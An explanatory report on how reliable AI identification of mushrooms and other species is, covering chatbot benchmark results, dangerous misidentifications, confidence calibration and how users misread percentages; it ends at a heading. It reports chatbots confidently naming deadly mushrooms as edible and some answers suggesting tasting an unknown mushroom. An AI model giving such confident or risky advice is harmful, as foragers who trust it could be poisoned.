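Mushroom Identificator covered 900 species in 2021. In *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation*, Claypool cites a US government figure of over 5,000 species of fleshy mushrooms in North America. Even if all 900 grew there, the app would have left out more than four-fifths of the continent's fleshy mushroom species.

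### Chatbots on 1,040 photographs

Many people now ask chatbots the same question. In September 2026 Quesma, a software company, tested the models behind several popular chatbots and published its code, the list of photographs and every answer. The photographs came from FungiTastic, a public collection that Czech researchers built from the Atlas of Danish Fungi. Experts had verified the species, in some cases with DNA. Quesma picked 55 species, mainly from Poland's official list of mushrooms approved for sale and from Wikipedia's list of deadly ones. The yellow knight (*Tricholoma equestre*) is on both lists, because some countries regard it as edible and others as deadly.

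Quesma used up to 20 photographs of each species, 1,040 in all. It asked each model for only the five most likely Latin names, in order, so the models could not add caveats. Quesma repeated the results in a follow-up, adding newer models.

| Model | First name right | Right name among five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 70% |
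| GLM-5.3 Flash | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 49% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the best result. Running the whole test on it cost about $4, against $19 for GPT-6 Astra, which is far stronger at mathematics and puzzles. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), an academic test of 15 models that accept both pictures and text, suggests why general ability is a poor guide to how well a model identifies mushrooms. The usual benchmarks for such models emphasise reasoning and language and contain few tasks that require telling near-identical things apart. Developers can therefore improve their scores without making the model better at telling a destroying angel (a deadly white relative of the death cap) from a button mushroom,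 which is the paper's example.

Quesma also told the models that the photographs came from Denmark. Unlike the location correction in dedicated apps, this didn't help, probably because a chatbot has only what it learned about Danish fungi in training.

The test scores may be too high because the photographs are public, and some models may have seen them in training. They may also be too low because the models get only one photograph of each mushroom, which is less than an expert would want. Quesma cites an iNaturalist project on Californian fungi that asks contributors for at least three: the mushroom where it grows, the cap, and the stem with the gills.

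The choice of species also matters, as it did in the plant tests. Quesma mixes easy species, such as the fly agaric, with small brown and white mushrooms that specialists find hard to identify, so a model's average score depends heavily on how many of each are on the list.

### Harmless and harmful confusions

Quesma sorted the wrong names by whether the species named was edible, inedible or poisonous. The table gives some of the results, pooled across all the models in the first test, including the weak ones.

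| Mushroom in the photograph | Wrong names the models gave | Share of answers | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | Edible species such as the brown birch bolete | 73% | Harmless |
| False saffron milkcap (edible) | Edible species such as the saffron milk cap | 48% | Harmless |
| Parasol mushroom (edible) | Poisonous species such as the green-spored parasol | 5% | Harmless, at the cost of a meal |
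| Death cap (deadly) | Poisonous species such as the destroying angel | 15% | Harmless, since the user still won't eat it |
| Death cap (deadly) | Edible species such as the grisette | 17% | Harmful |
| Funeral bell (deadly) | Edible species such as the sheathed woodtuft | 23% | Harmful |
| Splendid webcap (deadly) | Edible species such as the chanterelle | 27% | Harmful |
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | Edible species such as the fairy ring champignon | 32% | Harmful |
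| Fool's funnel (deadly) | Edible species such as the miller | 49% | Harmful |

The models named the hornbeam bolete correctly only 9% of the time and the fool's funnel 30% of the time, but their mistakes on the fool's funnel were more dangerous. The fool's funnel is poisonous, and about half of all answers for it were the names of edible species. Nearly all the wrong names for the bolete were those of other edible mushrooms, so a cook who believed them would come to no harm.

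The fool's funnel, a small whitish mushroom that grows in grass, contains the poison muscarine, which usually acts within two hours. The first symptoms of death cap poisoning take eight to ten hours to appear on average, according to the toxicology review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026). Someone who ate a death cap because an app misidentified it would notice nothing wrong during the meal or the evening after it.

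The models also differed in how often they misidentified poisonous mushrooms as edible species. The rate was about 12% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, the most accurate models in the first round, and over a third for Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low rate only because it often gave no identification.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the mushrooms a beginner picks is poisonous, and that the model gives an edible name to 90% of the edible ones. Out of 1,000 mushrooms, 810 of the 900 edible ones would get an edible name, and so would 12% of the poisonous ones, or 12 out of 100. About one in 70 of the mushrooms with an edible name would therefore be poisonous, and a beginner who ate one of these mushrooms a week would eat a poisonous one after about 16 months on average. The risk rises quickly as poisonous species become more common.

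High accuracy can even be a reason for suspicion if the species list is short. *Combination Ensemble and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for High-Accuracy Classification* reports a laboratory classifier that was 97.36% accurate on 24 species of wild mushroom, all of them edible, so no mistake on that test could be dangerous. But if an app used this classifier and someone photographed a death cap, it could only return the name of an edible mushroom. The 97.36% would still correctly describe its performance on the 24 listed species.

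Dimitrova and colleagues say the reliability of mushroom apps varies, and advise doctors not to use them in place of expert identification. They are concerned with patients who have already eaten something, for whom a wrong name could also lead to the wrong treatment.

### What a photograph leaves out

Some of the harmful confusions in the table would be hard for anyone to avoid, because a photograph doesn't show what separates the two species. The fool's funnel and the miller, for example, are both pale, with gills that run a little way down the stem. The miller smells strongly of raw flour, while the fool's funnel has only a faint smell. Their spores also differ in colour, which foragers check by leaving a cap gills-down on paper for several hours to collect a spore print. The miller's print is pinkish and the fool's funnel's is white. A better classifier can't recover a smell or a spore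 print from a photograph, although it may learn other clues that help.

A photograph can show the base of the stem only if the photographer knows to dig it up. *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026), a Chinese state television report on using AI to identify mushrooms, describes two white mushrooms that differ there. A deadly relative of the death cap has a ring on its stem and a sac at its base. The white termite mushroom, a prized edible, has no ring, and a long root connects it to the nest below. A phone picture of the two caps misses both differences. The report also describes a poisonous mushroom that closely resembles the oyster mushroom but glows in the dark, which a daytime photograph would not show.

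The substrate, or what the mushroom grows on, is also often missing. Shiitake grow on dead hardwood, so a supposed shiitake coming up through soil should raise doubts. But the wood may be buried, and once a mushroom is on a kitchen table, its substrate can't be seen.

Some apps prompt users for part of this information. Laurie Hazard tested identification apps in the field during the 2021 and 2022 mushroom seasons for a French pharmacy thesis (Hazard (2023), *Risques d'intoxication liés à la consommation de champignons et applications d'identification mycologique*). One of them, Champignouf, the French name of Mushroom Identificator, has screens for entering whether the mushroom grows on wood, what is under the cap and whether the stem has a ring. It also shows several warnings along the way. The user's answers can supply what the photograph lacks if they are correct. A beginner may not know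 that a ring can fall off, and would then truthfully report that the stem has none.

### What chatbots write around a wrong name

Quesma's first test did not allow the models to express doubt, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. In the follow-up, Quesma showed nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species, asked "What mushroom is that?" and let them answer freely.

The chatbots also often failed to name the right species. Gemini 3.8 Flash named it 64% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 17%. GPT-6 Astra was right 54% of the time when it had to give a name but 32% when it didn't, probably in part because it could then stop at a genus or ask for more pictures. Almost every wrong name came with a warning, though, and Quesma found only one error with no warning at all in 3,240 answers. It also lists four serious errors that carried some caution about the identification, two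 by Claude Fable 5.1 on the chestnut dapperling and two by Claude Sonnet 5 on the yellow knight.

The only answer without a warning came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model. The photograph showed a brown roll-rim, a deadly species, with a cracked cap. Gemini identified it as a shiitake without hedging. The soil was evidence against this identification, but Gemini's answer discounted it with the explanation that shiitake sometimes grow from buried wood and so look as if they are growing from the soil.

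Quesma chose that photograph as a striking example and published eight answers to it. Five gave shiitake, two gave the scaly sawgill and one gave the shaggy parasol, all of which Quesma classes as edible. A worried user who asked a second chatbot would probably have felt reassured. But chatbots are trained on much of the same material and are given the same picture, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have each handled the mushroom.

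The answers were more worrying for a photograph, taken from above, of a death cap that slugs had partly eaten. Of the nine answers Quesma published, seven suggested a brittlegill and didn't mention the death cap. All nine warned against eating the mushroom on the strength of a photograph, but a couple of the warnings mentioned only stomach upsets. That is the risk with an unpleasant brittlegill, but it seriously understates the danger of a death cap.

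Four of the nine answers also mentioned tasting the mushroom, and one described nibbling a tiny piece and spitting it out as standard practice. Specialists do use this test to tell some brittlegills apart, but only once they know the mushroom is a brittlegill, which a beginner relying on the chatbot doesn't. An answer could therefore tell the user not to eat the mushroom and also give them a reason to taste it.

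The better answers considered how bad a mistake would be. One model, shown a photograph of fool's funnels, listed three candidates, two of them edible, and explained how to tell them apart by smell, gills and spore print. It then advised treating the mushrooms as poisonous, because the deadly candidate was a strong match and grew in that kind of place. Four of the eight published answers to this photograph put an edible species first, though each added a warning.

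A less formal check in China found a similar pattern. 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) reports that fact-checkers in Hangzhou gave several AI tools the same mushroom photograph. Some tools said the mushroom was definitely poisonous, some named only a genus, and some explained how to identify it. All included safety advice.

Quesma also counted how often the models asked for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside, a spore print or the habitat. GPT-6 Astra asked 88% of the time when its guess was right and every time when it was wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked 32% of the time when right and 81% when wrong. Astra's approach is safer, but because it asks nearly every time, users can infer little from the request about whether a particular name is wrong.

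A request for more evidence from Gemini is a fairly good warning sign, but a name given without one can still be wrong. If every answer that missed the species counts as wrong, Gemini was right without asking for more evidence in about 44% of its answers and wrong without asking in about 7%, so roughly one in seven answers without a request was wrong. All of these photographs showed poisonous mushrooms.

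Quesma tested the models this way only on poisonous species, so its results don't show how often a chatbot gives the same "don't eat it" warning for an edible chanterelle. If it does so nearly every time, the warning is sound general advice but doesn't help the user tell a safe mushroom from a deadly one.

An app can also leave out a model's warnings. Developers can build an identification app on any of these models and have it request only a list of names, as Quesma's first test did. The app would then show the fool's funnel as a miller without the text that normally surrounds the mistake. Quesma considers developers who restrict a model's answers in this way responsible for communicating the risk.

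## Does a higher confidence score mean the name is more likely to be right?

A higher score usually means the name is more likely to be right, as long as the scores come from the same app and the photographs resemble the ones its developers trained it on. But a score of 0.9 often doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right, and the gap between the score and the actual chance varies with the species, the place and the quality of the picture.

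In a study of diatoms, the single-celled algae that biologists use to judge water quality, a classifier did better on images where its confidence score was high. N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, trained it on microscope images of 759 kinds of diatom. Its macro-F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications and gives every species equal weight, was 90% on all the test images and 99% on the two-thirds that scored at least 0.934. Part of the rise probably comes from rare species dropping out, since several never reached the cut-off.

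That result doesn't show whether answers scored 0.934 are right 93.4% of the time, which is a question about calibration.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

Pr(the name is right | the score is p) = p

In other words, of all the answers with a score of 0.7, exactly 70% are right, and the same holds for every other score. Nobody can check this on a single answer, because a mushroom either is a death cap or isn't. Testers need a large set of photographs whose species they know. They sort the answers into groups with similar scores, often 15 of them, and compare each group's average score with the share of its names that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

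calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average score in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose an app gives 200 answers. Half of them have an average score of 0.9, and 75 of those 100 are right, so the gap is 0.15. The other half have an average score of 0.6, and 55 are right, so the gap is 0.05. The calibration error weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, which gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. The average score is too high in both groups, so the app is overconfident.

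The vertical bars in the formula stop gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. If 75 names had been right in the lower-scoring group too, its scores would have been 0.15 too low, and the calibration error would have risen to 0.15. But the 200 scores would still have averaged 0.75, and 150 of the 200 names would have been right, so anyone who compared only these overall figures would have thought the app perfectly calibrated.

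A score can have a small calibration error and still not be useful. An app that is right 70% of the time and prints 70% beside every name has no calibration error, but its users can't tell from the score which names are more likely to be wrong.

The measure also treats the test labels as correct, so wrong labels like those on some of the British plant photographs can make confidence scores look too high. Diatom specialists sometimes disagree about the same specimen, according to N'gadi and colleagues, so some pictures have no undisputed answer to check against.

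Testers normally check only the first name's score. In the walker's example, the app listed an edible brittlegill first and the death cap second with 29%. A good result on this test would be little evidence that the 29% was accurate.

### Temperature scaling

Classifiers that use softmax tend to be overconfident, as Picek and colleagues note of networks like the ones behind their mushroom app. The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number, T, before the softmax step:

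share of species k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A T above 1 narrows the gaps between the raw scores, which lowers the top share. With T = 2, the death cap that scored 87% in the earlier example falls back to 67%. The first name doesn't change, so the app is right just as often. A user who saw the percentages drop after such an update might wrongly conclude that the app had got worse.

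To choose T, developers run the classifier on photographs that they kept out of training and whose species they know. They pick the T that gives the smallest total of −ln(share of the correct species), a penalty that grows steeply as that share nears zero. N'gadi and colleagues did this with 2,835 diatom images and got T = 2.12, which cut the calibration error from 0.117 to 0.055.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 95% accuracy reported for the same classifier. Scores can't exceed 1, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than five points on average. If all the figures describe the same images, some scores must have been too low to produce a calibration error of almost 12 points. A T above 1 lowers high scores further, which may be why half the error remained.

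### Why the correction can fail in the field

Developers usually choose T using photographs from the same collection as the training photographs. That value suits the collection, but photographs from elsewhere may need a different one.

*Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) tested four classifiers on eight sets of bird song recordings with expert labels. For Perch v2, the best calibrated of the four overall, the calibration error was 1.4 points on one set and 22.5 on another. Over all the recordings it was 0.9 points, lower than on any single set. A developer could truthfully publish that overall figure even though the scores would be far off for users in some places.

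The team then chose one temperature on a single set of recordings and applied it to the others. On one set, this reduced the average overconfidence of a classifier called AudioProtoPNet from 11.7 points to 0.2. On another, it took the classifier's scores from an average of 1.2 points too low to about 12 points too low. The team reports this as a deterioration of 938%, which exaggerates the harm. The scores were already poor before the correction, with 6.5 points of overconfidence and 7.7 of underconfidence that mostly cancelled out in the average.

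A local correction worked much better. The researchers used the labeled first ten minutes of each recording set to choose two numbers for each species: a temperature and a constant that moves the species' scores up or down. This improved the average scores for nearly every combination of classifier and recording set. But a lay user can't make this correction, because it requires labels from someone who already knows which birds are singing.

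Scores can also be too low in the field. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for camera traps, the automatic cameras that photograph passing animals, in African tropical forests. On field videos from Uganda, its calibration error was 0.17, mostly because its scores were lower than its actual accuracy. The classifier averages its scores over the frames of a video, which may have lowered the top score. An ecologist who discarded every video scoring below 0.8 would probably lose many correct names.

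### Unlisted species and poor photographs

When a user photographs a species that is not on the app's list, the app should ideally give a low score. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested whether that happens. They trained classifiers on iNaturalist photographs of 3,427 species from 25 orders (broad groups such as the owls), then tested them on 3,427 other species from the same orders. The classifiers only had to name the order, so there was a correct answer even for species that were not in the training data.

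For one widely used type of network, accuracy fell from 76% on the familiar species to 64% on the new ones, while the average confidence score fell only from 87% to 83%. Temperature scaling on the familiar species reduced their calibration error to 1.4 points, but the error for the new species remained at 8.3 points. The right temperature for the new species would have closed most of that gap, but choosing it requires knowing which photographs show new species, and they can't be identified from the scores. A cut-off that flagged 5% of the familiar photographs as suspicious caught only 6% of the new ones, hardly better than chance.

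A phone app that names species is in a worse position than these classifiers. If a mushroom isn't on its list, any species it gives is wrong, so no score above zero is justified. But the test may exaggerate the problem for real apps, since Su and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. When they started from a network already trained on a large general image collection, as Picek and colleagues did, overconfidence on unfamiliar types shrank by about a third but didn't disappear. That check used a general image collection rather than iNaturalist.

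In the general collection, overconfidence about new types tended to be greatest in broad groups with few trained types, which included fungi. Confidence stayed well calibrated for dogs, which had 117 types in training. This is only a tendency across 25 groups and doesn't establish what happens in any one of them, but it may apply to mushroom apps, which leave out most species.

Poor photographs lower the score more than unlisted species do. Su and colleagues added effects such as blur and noise to pictures of familiar species until accuracy dropped as much as it did for the unlisted species, about 13 points on the iNaturalist photographs. The average score then fell by 8.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the unlisted species. A low score on a blurred picture is therefore a useful hint to take another picture. But the score still fell by only about two-thirds as much as the accuracy, so a name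 from a bad photograph deserves less trust than its percentage suggests.

Earlier research reviewed in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this. It found that calibration gets worse when the data shift, even where accuracy partly holds up.

A sharp, well-lit photograph of a mushroom that isn't on the app's list is therefore the most misleading case, because nothing in the picture lowers the score and a better picture won't help.

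### The same app in two woods

A score can also mislead when nothing is wrong with the photograph or the species list, simply because the mix of species has changed. Suppose an app has to separate an edible mushroom, E, from a poisonous look-alike, T. It gives the name E to 95% of the true E and, by mistake, to 10% of the T. If t is the share of finds that are T, then

share of "E" answers that are wrong = 0.10 × t / [0.10 × t + 0.95 × (1 − t)]

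The table shows what happens to 10,000 finds as T becomes more common.

| Share of finds that are poisonous T | True E with the name "E" | Poisonous T with the name "E" | Share of "E" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,025 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 7,600 | 200 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 9.5% |

The app is equally good in all three cases, and would give the same photograph the same score in each. But an "E" answer is wrong about 17 times as often in the last wood as in the first. If the developers had calibrated the scores to finds like those in the first wood, "E" answers in the last wood would have an average score of about 99% but be right only about 90% of the time.

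The base-rate correction from the first section would fix this if the app had data on how common T was among this person's finds. Location models use what other people have recorded in the area, and may not distinguish between two woods a mile apart even if only one has oaks and death caps. The base rate also depends on people's habits. A beginner who picks every white mushroom has a different base rate from an experienced neighbour who walks past most of them, and poison centres receive photographs because someone has already eaten something or fallen ill.

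### Rare species

The same arithmetic makes answers that name a rare species unreliable. Suppose one in every 1,000 plants people photograph is a certain rare orchid, and an app recognizes it 95% of the time but also gives its name to 1% of other plants. Out of 100,000 photographs, the app correctly names 95 of the 100 orchids but also gives the orchid's name to 999 other plants, so fewer than 9% of the answers that name the orchid are right.

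Classifiers differ in how reliable their scores are for rare species. In the diatom study, N'gadi and colleagues found that every test image of certain rare species scored below the 0.934 cut-off, as a user would want. Schwinger and colleagues found that two of their four bird-song classifiers were overconfident about rarer species, while the other two were mostly underconfident about both rare and common species.

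*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects 28 kinds of British mammal and bird, along with people and the poles researchers use to calibrate cameras. Across all 48,165 labelled examples, the average score was at least 0.95 for every class. Curlew chicks averaged 0.969 with only 274 examples, and the calibration poles averaged 0.954 with 151.

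Fergus and colleagues take this as a sign that the program has learned the small classes as well as the large ones. They also warn that the score does not measure correctness, because a detector "can be confidently wrong". Most of the pictures behind these averages were used in training. The averages on the held-out pictures were just as high, but those came from the same pool of sites and cameras. On similar pictures, 98.8% of the program's detections were correct, so the high scores roughly matched its accuracy there. At a new site, accuracy could fall while the scores stayed high. Fergus and colleagues cite an American camera-trap model whose accuracy fell to 81.8% on Canadian pictures of the same species.

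### What a BirdNET score means

BirdNET gives each detection a score between 0 and 1, which its documentation calls confidence. Wood and Kahl (2024), in *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs*, explain that these scores resemble probabilities but have no unit. A higher score generally means the name is more likely to be right, but the relationship varies by species. Kahl is one of BirdNET's developers, so this is close to an official interpretation.

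Wood and Kahl suggest two ways to use the scores. A researcher can listen to every detection above a chosen score, or convert the scores into probabilities. For the conversion, somebody checks a sample of detections of one species and marks each as right or wrong. A method called logistic regression then fits a curve to the results:

chance of being right = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a + b × score))]

The numbers a and b are different for each species. As an invented example, suppose a is −4 and b is 10 for a wren, while a is −6 and b is 8 for a swallow. At a score of 0.7, a wren identification is right 95% of the time and a swallow identification 40%. A researcher who wants detections that are right at least 90% of the time can accept wrens with a score of 0.62 or higher, but can't accept swallows at any score, because even a score of 1 means only an 88% chance of being right.

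The BirdNET Team's software tool *birdnet calc threshold* does this calculation and returns a minimum score for each species. Thompson, Ducey and colleagues (2025), in *A post‐processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition*, also recommend a separate threshold for each species. After they filtered BirdNET's output from Vermont with their own method, the mix of species resembled the one from counts by human observers.

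*A global assessment of BirdNET performance* reports that the best threshold also depends on the purpose, and that scores separate true from false detections better in some parts of the world than in others. It used a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when raising the threshold removes false detections without losing many true ones. The measure was between 0.16 and 0.23 in North America, Oceania and Europe, but only 0.03 to 0.04 in Africa and Asia. A high score in Africa or Asia is therefore weaker evidence that the name is right than the same score in the other three regions.

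All these methods suit a researcher with thousands of recordings of a few species. A walker who gets "almost certain" beside a bird's name has no curve for that species and no way to make one. When the app has identified a bird song, a second detection a minute later, or a look at the bird, is better evidence of whether the name is right than a score of 0.8 instead of 0.7.

### When a chatbot states its confidence

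Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, tested whether chatbot models' stated confidence matches their results. The 161 questions cover images from biology laboratories, such as gels, cell counts and diagrams of molecules. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1, for a guess, to 5, for a clear interpretation with little uncertainty. A rating of 4 meant "likely correct".

Among the seven models that gave enough low ratings for a comparison, answers with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. But even the best model was right only 30% of the time when it gave a 4 or 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, so their ratings couldn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

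None of the images was a photograph of a species, and the questions were hard for these models. The top two got only 26.5% right without extra tools, while the best model in Quesma's mushroom test named 65% of the species. A model that is right more often will look less overconfident even if it states the same confidence, so the 30% figure shouldn't be applied to mushrooms. The models gave their answers high ratings even though the images were difficult, and that tendency probably does carry over. The test also didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Quesma tested on mushrooms.

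### Which species, or is it safe?

Even a perfectly calibrated score measures only how likely the first name is to be right. A forager needs to know how likely the mushroom is to be poisonous, which the score doesn't measure.

Two photographs can both give an edible species a score of 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 going to edible relatives in one case and to the death cap in the other. An app that shows only one name and one percentage displays both results identically, though the first mushroom is harmless either way and the second has a one-in-twenty chance of being deadly. A safety estimate would have to add up the scores of every poisonous species on the list, adjust them for what grows nearby, and allow for poisonous species that aren't on the list. Training a classifier on just two labels, "edible" and "poisonous", wouldn't avoid the problem, because it would only learn what the species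 under each label look like.

The acceptable error rate also depends on how the name is used. Names that are right 99% of the time are excellent for a list of garden birds. Someone who ate 100 meals of wild mushrooms identified with the same accuracy would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong identification. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, but the percentage doesn't show which ones. It also doesn't account for cooking, and some edible species, such as morels, are poisonous raw.

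Picek and colleagues write that their Danish mushroom app shows the ten most likely species without probabilities, because they feared that a high figure could lead someone to eat a toxic mushroom. If every score is below 0.5, the app tells the user that the result is uncertain and that the species may be one it cannot recognise or the picture may contain no mushroom. It always warns users not to rely on the results to tell edible species from inedible ones.

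## What do lay users think the confidence means?

The Danish developers were guessing how users would interpret a high percentage. Few researchers have asked people who use an identification app how they judge its answers. Kim and colleagues asked 20 users of the bird app Merlin in hour-long interviews in the summer of 2022. Merlin lists the likely birds without a score, so the interviews show how people judge an identification when the app gives no number.

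### The Merlin interviews

The researchers posted a screening survey on Twitter and in chat groups for birding, conservation and their own institution. From the replies they chose people who differed as much as possible in what they knew about birds and about AI. Seven were beginners with birds, six had some years of practice or could name most local species, and seven had long experience or did bird-related work. A few developed AI systems for a living, and two didn't know Merlin uses AI. All but one used the app at least once a week, so the interviews leave out people who had tried Merlin and given up on it.

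Most of the 20 users thought Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten and called it trustworthy. They based this on their own experience with the app, and many also mentioned the reputation of its maker, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. One beginner reasoned that an app with so many users must be fairly accurate. Another said "As far as I know, it's been perfect" and added that they didn't know enough about birds to notice a mistake.

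Kim and colleagues considered nine out of ten a fair estimate, partly because one of Merlin's developers had given a similar figure for good photographs. The estimate fits sound identification less well, since Merlin detected far fewer birds than the surveyors did in the Maine forest counts. Users can notice when Merlin gives a wrong name, but they rarely notice when it misses a bird, so their estimate probably covers only the names it gives.

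Although the users trusted the app, they didn't accept every answer. Some asked themselves whether the bird was common in the area, and doubted Merlin when it named a very rare one. This is a sensible check, but Merlin has usually already taken place and season into account, so a user who believes a name because the bird is common nearby is partly counting the same evidence twice. One user was more sceptical about the small brown birds that experts also struggle to identify. Others compared their photograph with Merlin's reference pictures, played its reference recordings until one matched, looked for a bird they had only heard, or asked more experienced birders. A few rejected any name they couldn't confirm, and one of them never adds a bird to their personal list based only on Merlin's sound identification.

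Most of these checks take some knowledge of birds. Three of the seven beginners said they couldn't judge whether Merlin was right, and one pointed out that they had no way to catch a mistake about a bird they couldn't see. These three most resemble the typical lay user of a species app.

None of the 20 users could recall deciding against using Merlin on an ordinary outing, where a mistake matters little. The interviewers then described two situations with more at stake. In the first, a vet can't identify a sick bird and needs to know the species to choose a treatment. Some users would have tried Merlin, and one was sure it was "not gonna tell you that a baby hawk is a chickadee". Others doubted that it could identify a bird that a vet couldn't. One suspected that the developers hadn't trained it on sick birds, and could "totally see it doing something crazy". That user had realized without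 any help from the app that it might fail on photographs unlike those it was trained on, but knew a great deal about AI.

The second situation was a game show with money at stake, where contestants could use only one source of help. Several users would have picked Merlin if time was short or the clue was a sound. Otherwise, they would have picked a field guide or other birders. Two would have used Merlin in both situations, mainly because it was familiar or easy, but familiarity and ease are not evidence that it is right.

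### What Merlin users wanted to know

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper based on the same interviews, reports what users wanted the app to explain. Eight of the 20 wanted Merlin to show how confident it was, so that they could decide when to believe it. One wanted a percentage, because without it "I just don't have a gauge of how correct it is". A beginner preferred words, such as a note that the match might not be exact, or an answer that named only the wren family.

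Five of the eight had moderate knowledge of birds, two were experienced, and one was a beginner who knew a lot about AI. With so few people, this pattern could be chance, but it makes sense. Someone who already checks some of Merlin's answers can use a score to decide which ones to check, while a beginner may not realise that the answers vary in quality.

The researchers also showed everyone mock-ups of possible explanations. In one, numbers beside features such as "long beak" showed how much each had counted for or against the name, with a total at the end. Three users liked the total because it told them how confident the app was. Seven asked for numbers that were easier to understand, and one of them wondered, "Like is 1.7 good?" Three of those seven were among the eight who had asked for a confidence display, so people who want one may still find numbers like these hard to understand.

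### What could "92%" mean?

Suppose an app identifies the walker's mushroom as a greencracked brittlegill and puts "92%" beside the name. If the score is well calibrated, the name has a 92% chance of being right. The walker could read it that way, but could also take it to mean how closely the photograph resembles a brittlegill, how accurate the app is in general, or what share of people agree with the name.

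Weather forecasts have given the public percentages for much longer than apps have, and people still disagree about what they mean. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey that asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what the phrase in the title meant. The choices were rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean the last. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. Europeans most often chose rain for 30% of the time, and they most often picked the forecasters' meaning as the worst of the three.

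Someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region, assumes that it will rain and that the percentage describes how long or how widely. Forecasters mean that it might not rain at all. Users make the same kind of mistake when they read an app's 92% confidence as a degree of resemblance, because they assume that the app has named the right species and that the number measures how well the mushroom fits it.

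It is understandable that users read the percentage as resemblance, since iNaturalist's percentage starts out as a visual match score and Google Lens shows similar images. But softmax turns modest differences between raw scores into large differences between percentages. If the death cap came second with 7%, the walker might conclude that the mushroom looked almost nothing like a death cap, even though the photograph could fit both species quite well. The resemblance reading also makes a mistake sound minor, because it suggests that a mushroom 92% like an edible one is nearly as safe to eat.

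Even people who take the figure as a chance need to know what it is a percentage of, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call the reference class. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem on the antidepressant Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. For a species app, the right reference class is all the answers that the app gives about the same score.

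Users can easily confuse one percentage with another. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) warns against assuming that an essay marked "98% AI-generated" has a 98% chance of being by AI. A walker could likewise take 92% to be the share of brittlegills that the app recognizes. That can be far from the share of its brittlegill answers that are right, as with the rare orchid.

Reading the confidence as the app's overall accuracy is a mistake, because the figure applies to a single identification. Someone who has seen the app give 92% to one photograph and 41% to another can work this out, but a first-time user can't. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a paper on telling users about an AI system's strengths and weaknesses, cites evidence that a model's stated confidence also changes how accurate people believe the model to be.

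The idea that the number counts people who agree also comes from the rain survey, where several people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. This is nearly right for some programs. *Beyond Predictions* explains that a random forest, which combines many small models, can report the proportion of them that gave a particular answer. The neural networks in species apps don't usually work this way, and no expert has seen the photograph when the score appears. iNaturalist users might understandably think the score reflects people's opinions, because other members review what they submit.

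A study on chatbots found a similar range of interpretations. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 in 2025. All of them used AI at least weekly, and they were shown designs with labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

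One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer ("you double-checked, you verified") and that they didn't need to check it themselves. This may be the most dangerous misreading for a forager, because the app derives the score from the same photograph as the name, without a second check. Another interviewee used confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is a good use of a well-calibrated score.

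Warren and colleagues cite research showing that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean, so expressing confidence in words doesn't remove the ambiguity. According to *Words or Numbers?* (2025), people who give out uncertain information tend to prefer words, because vague wording protects their credibility when a forecast fails, while those who receive it prefer the precision of numbers. Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages, but some complained that a percentage was vague too, since nothing explained how the system had arrived at it.

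### Does the misreading matter?

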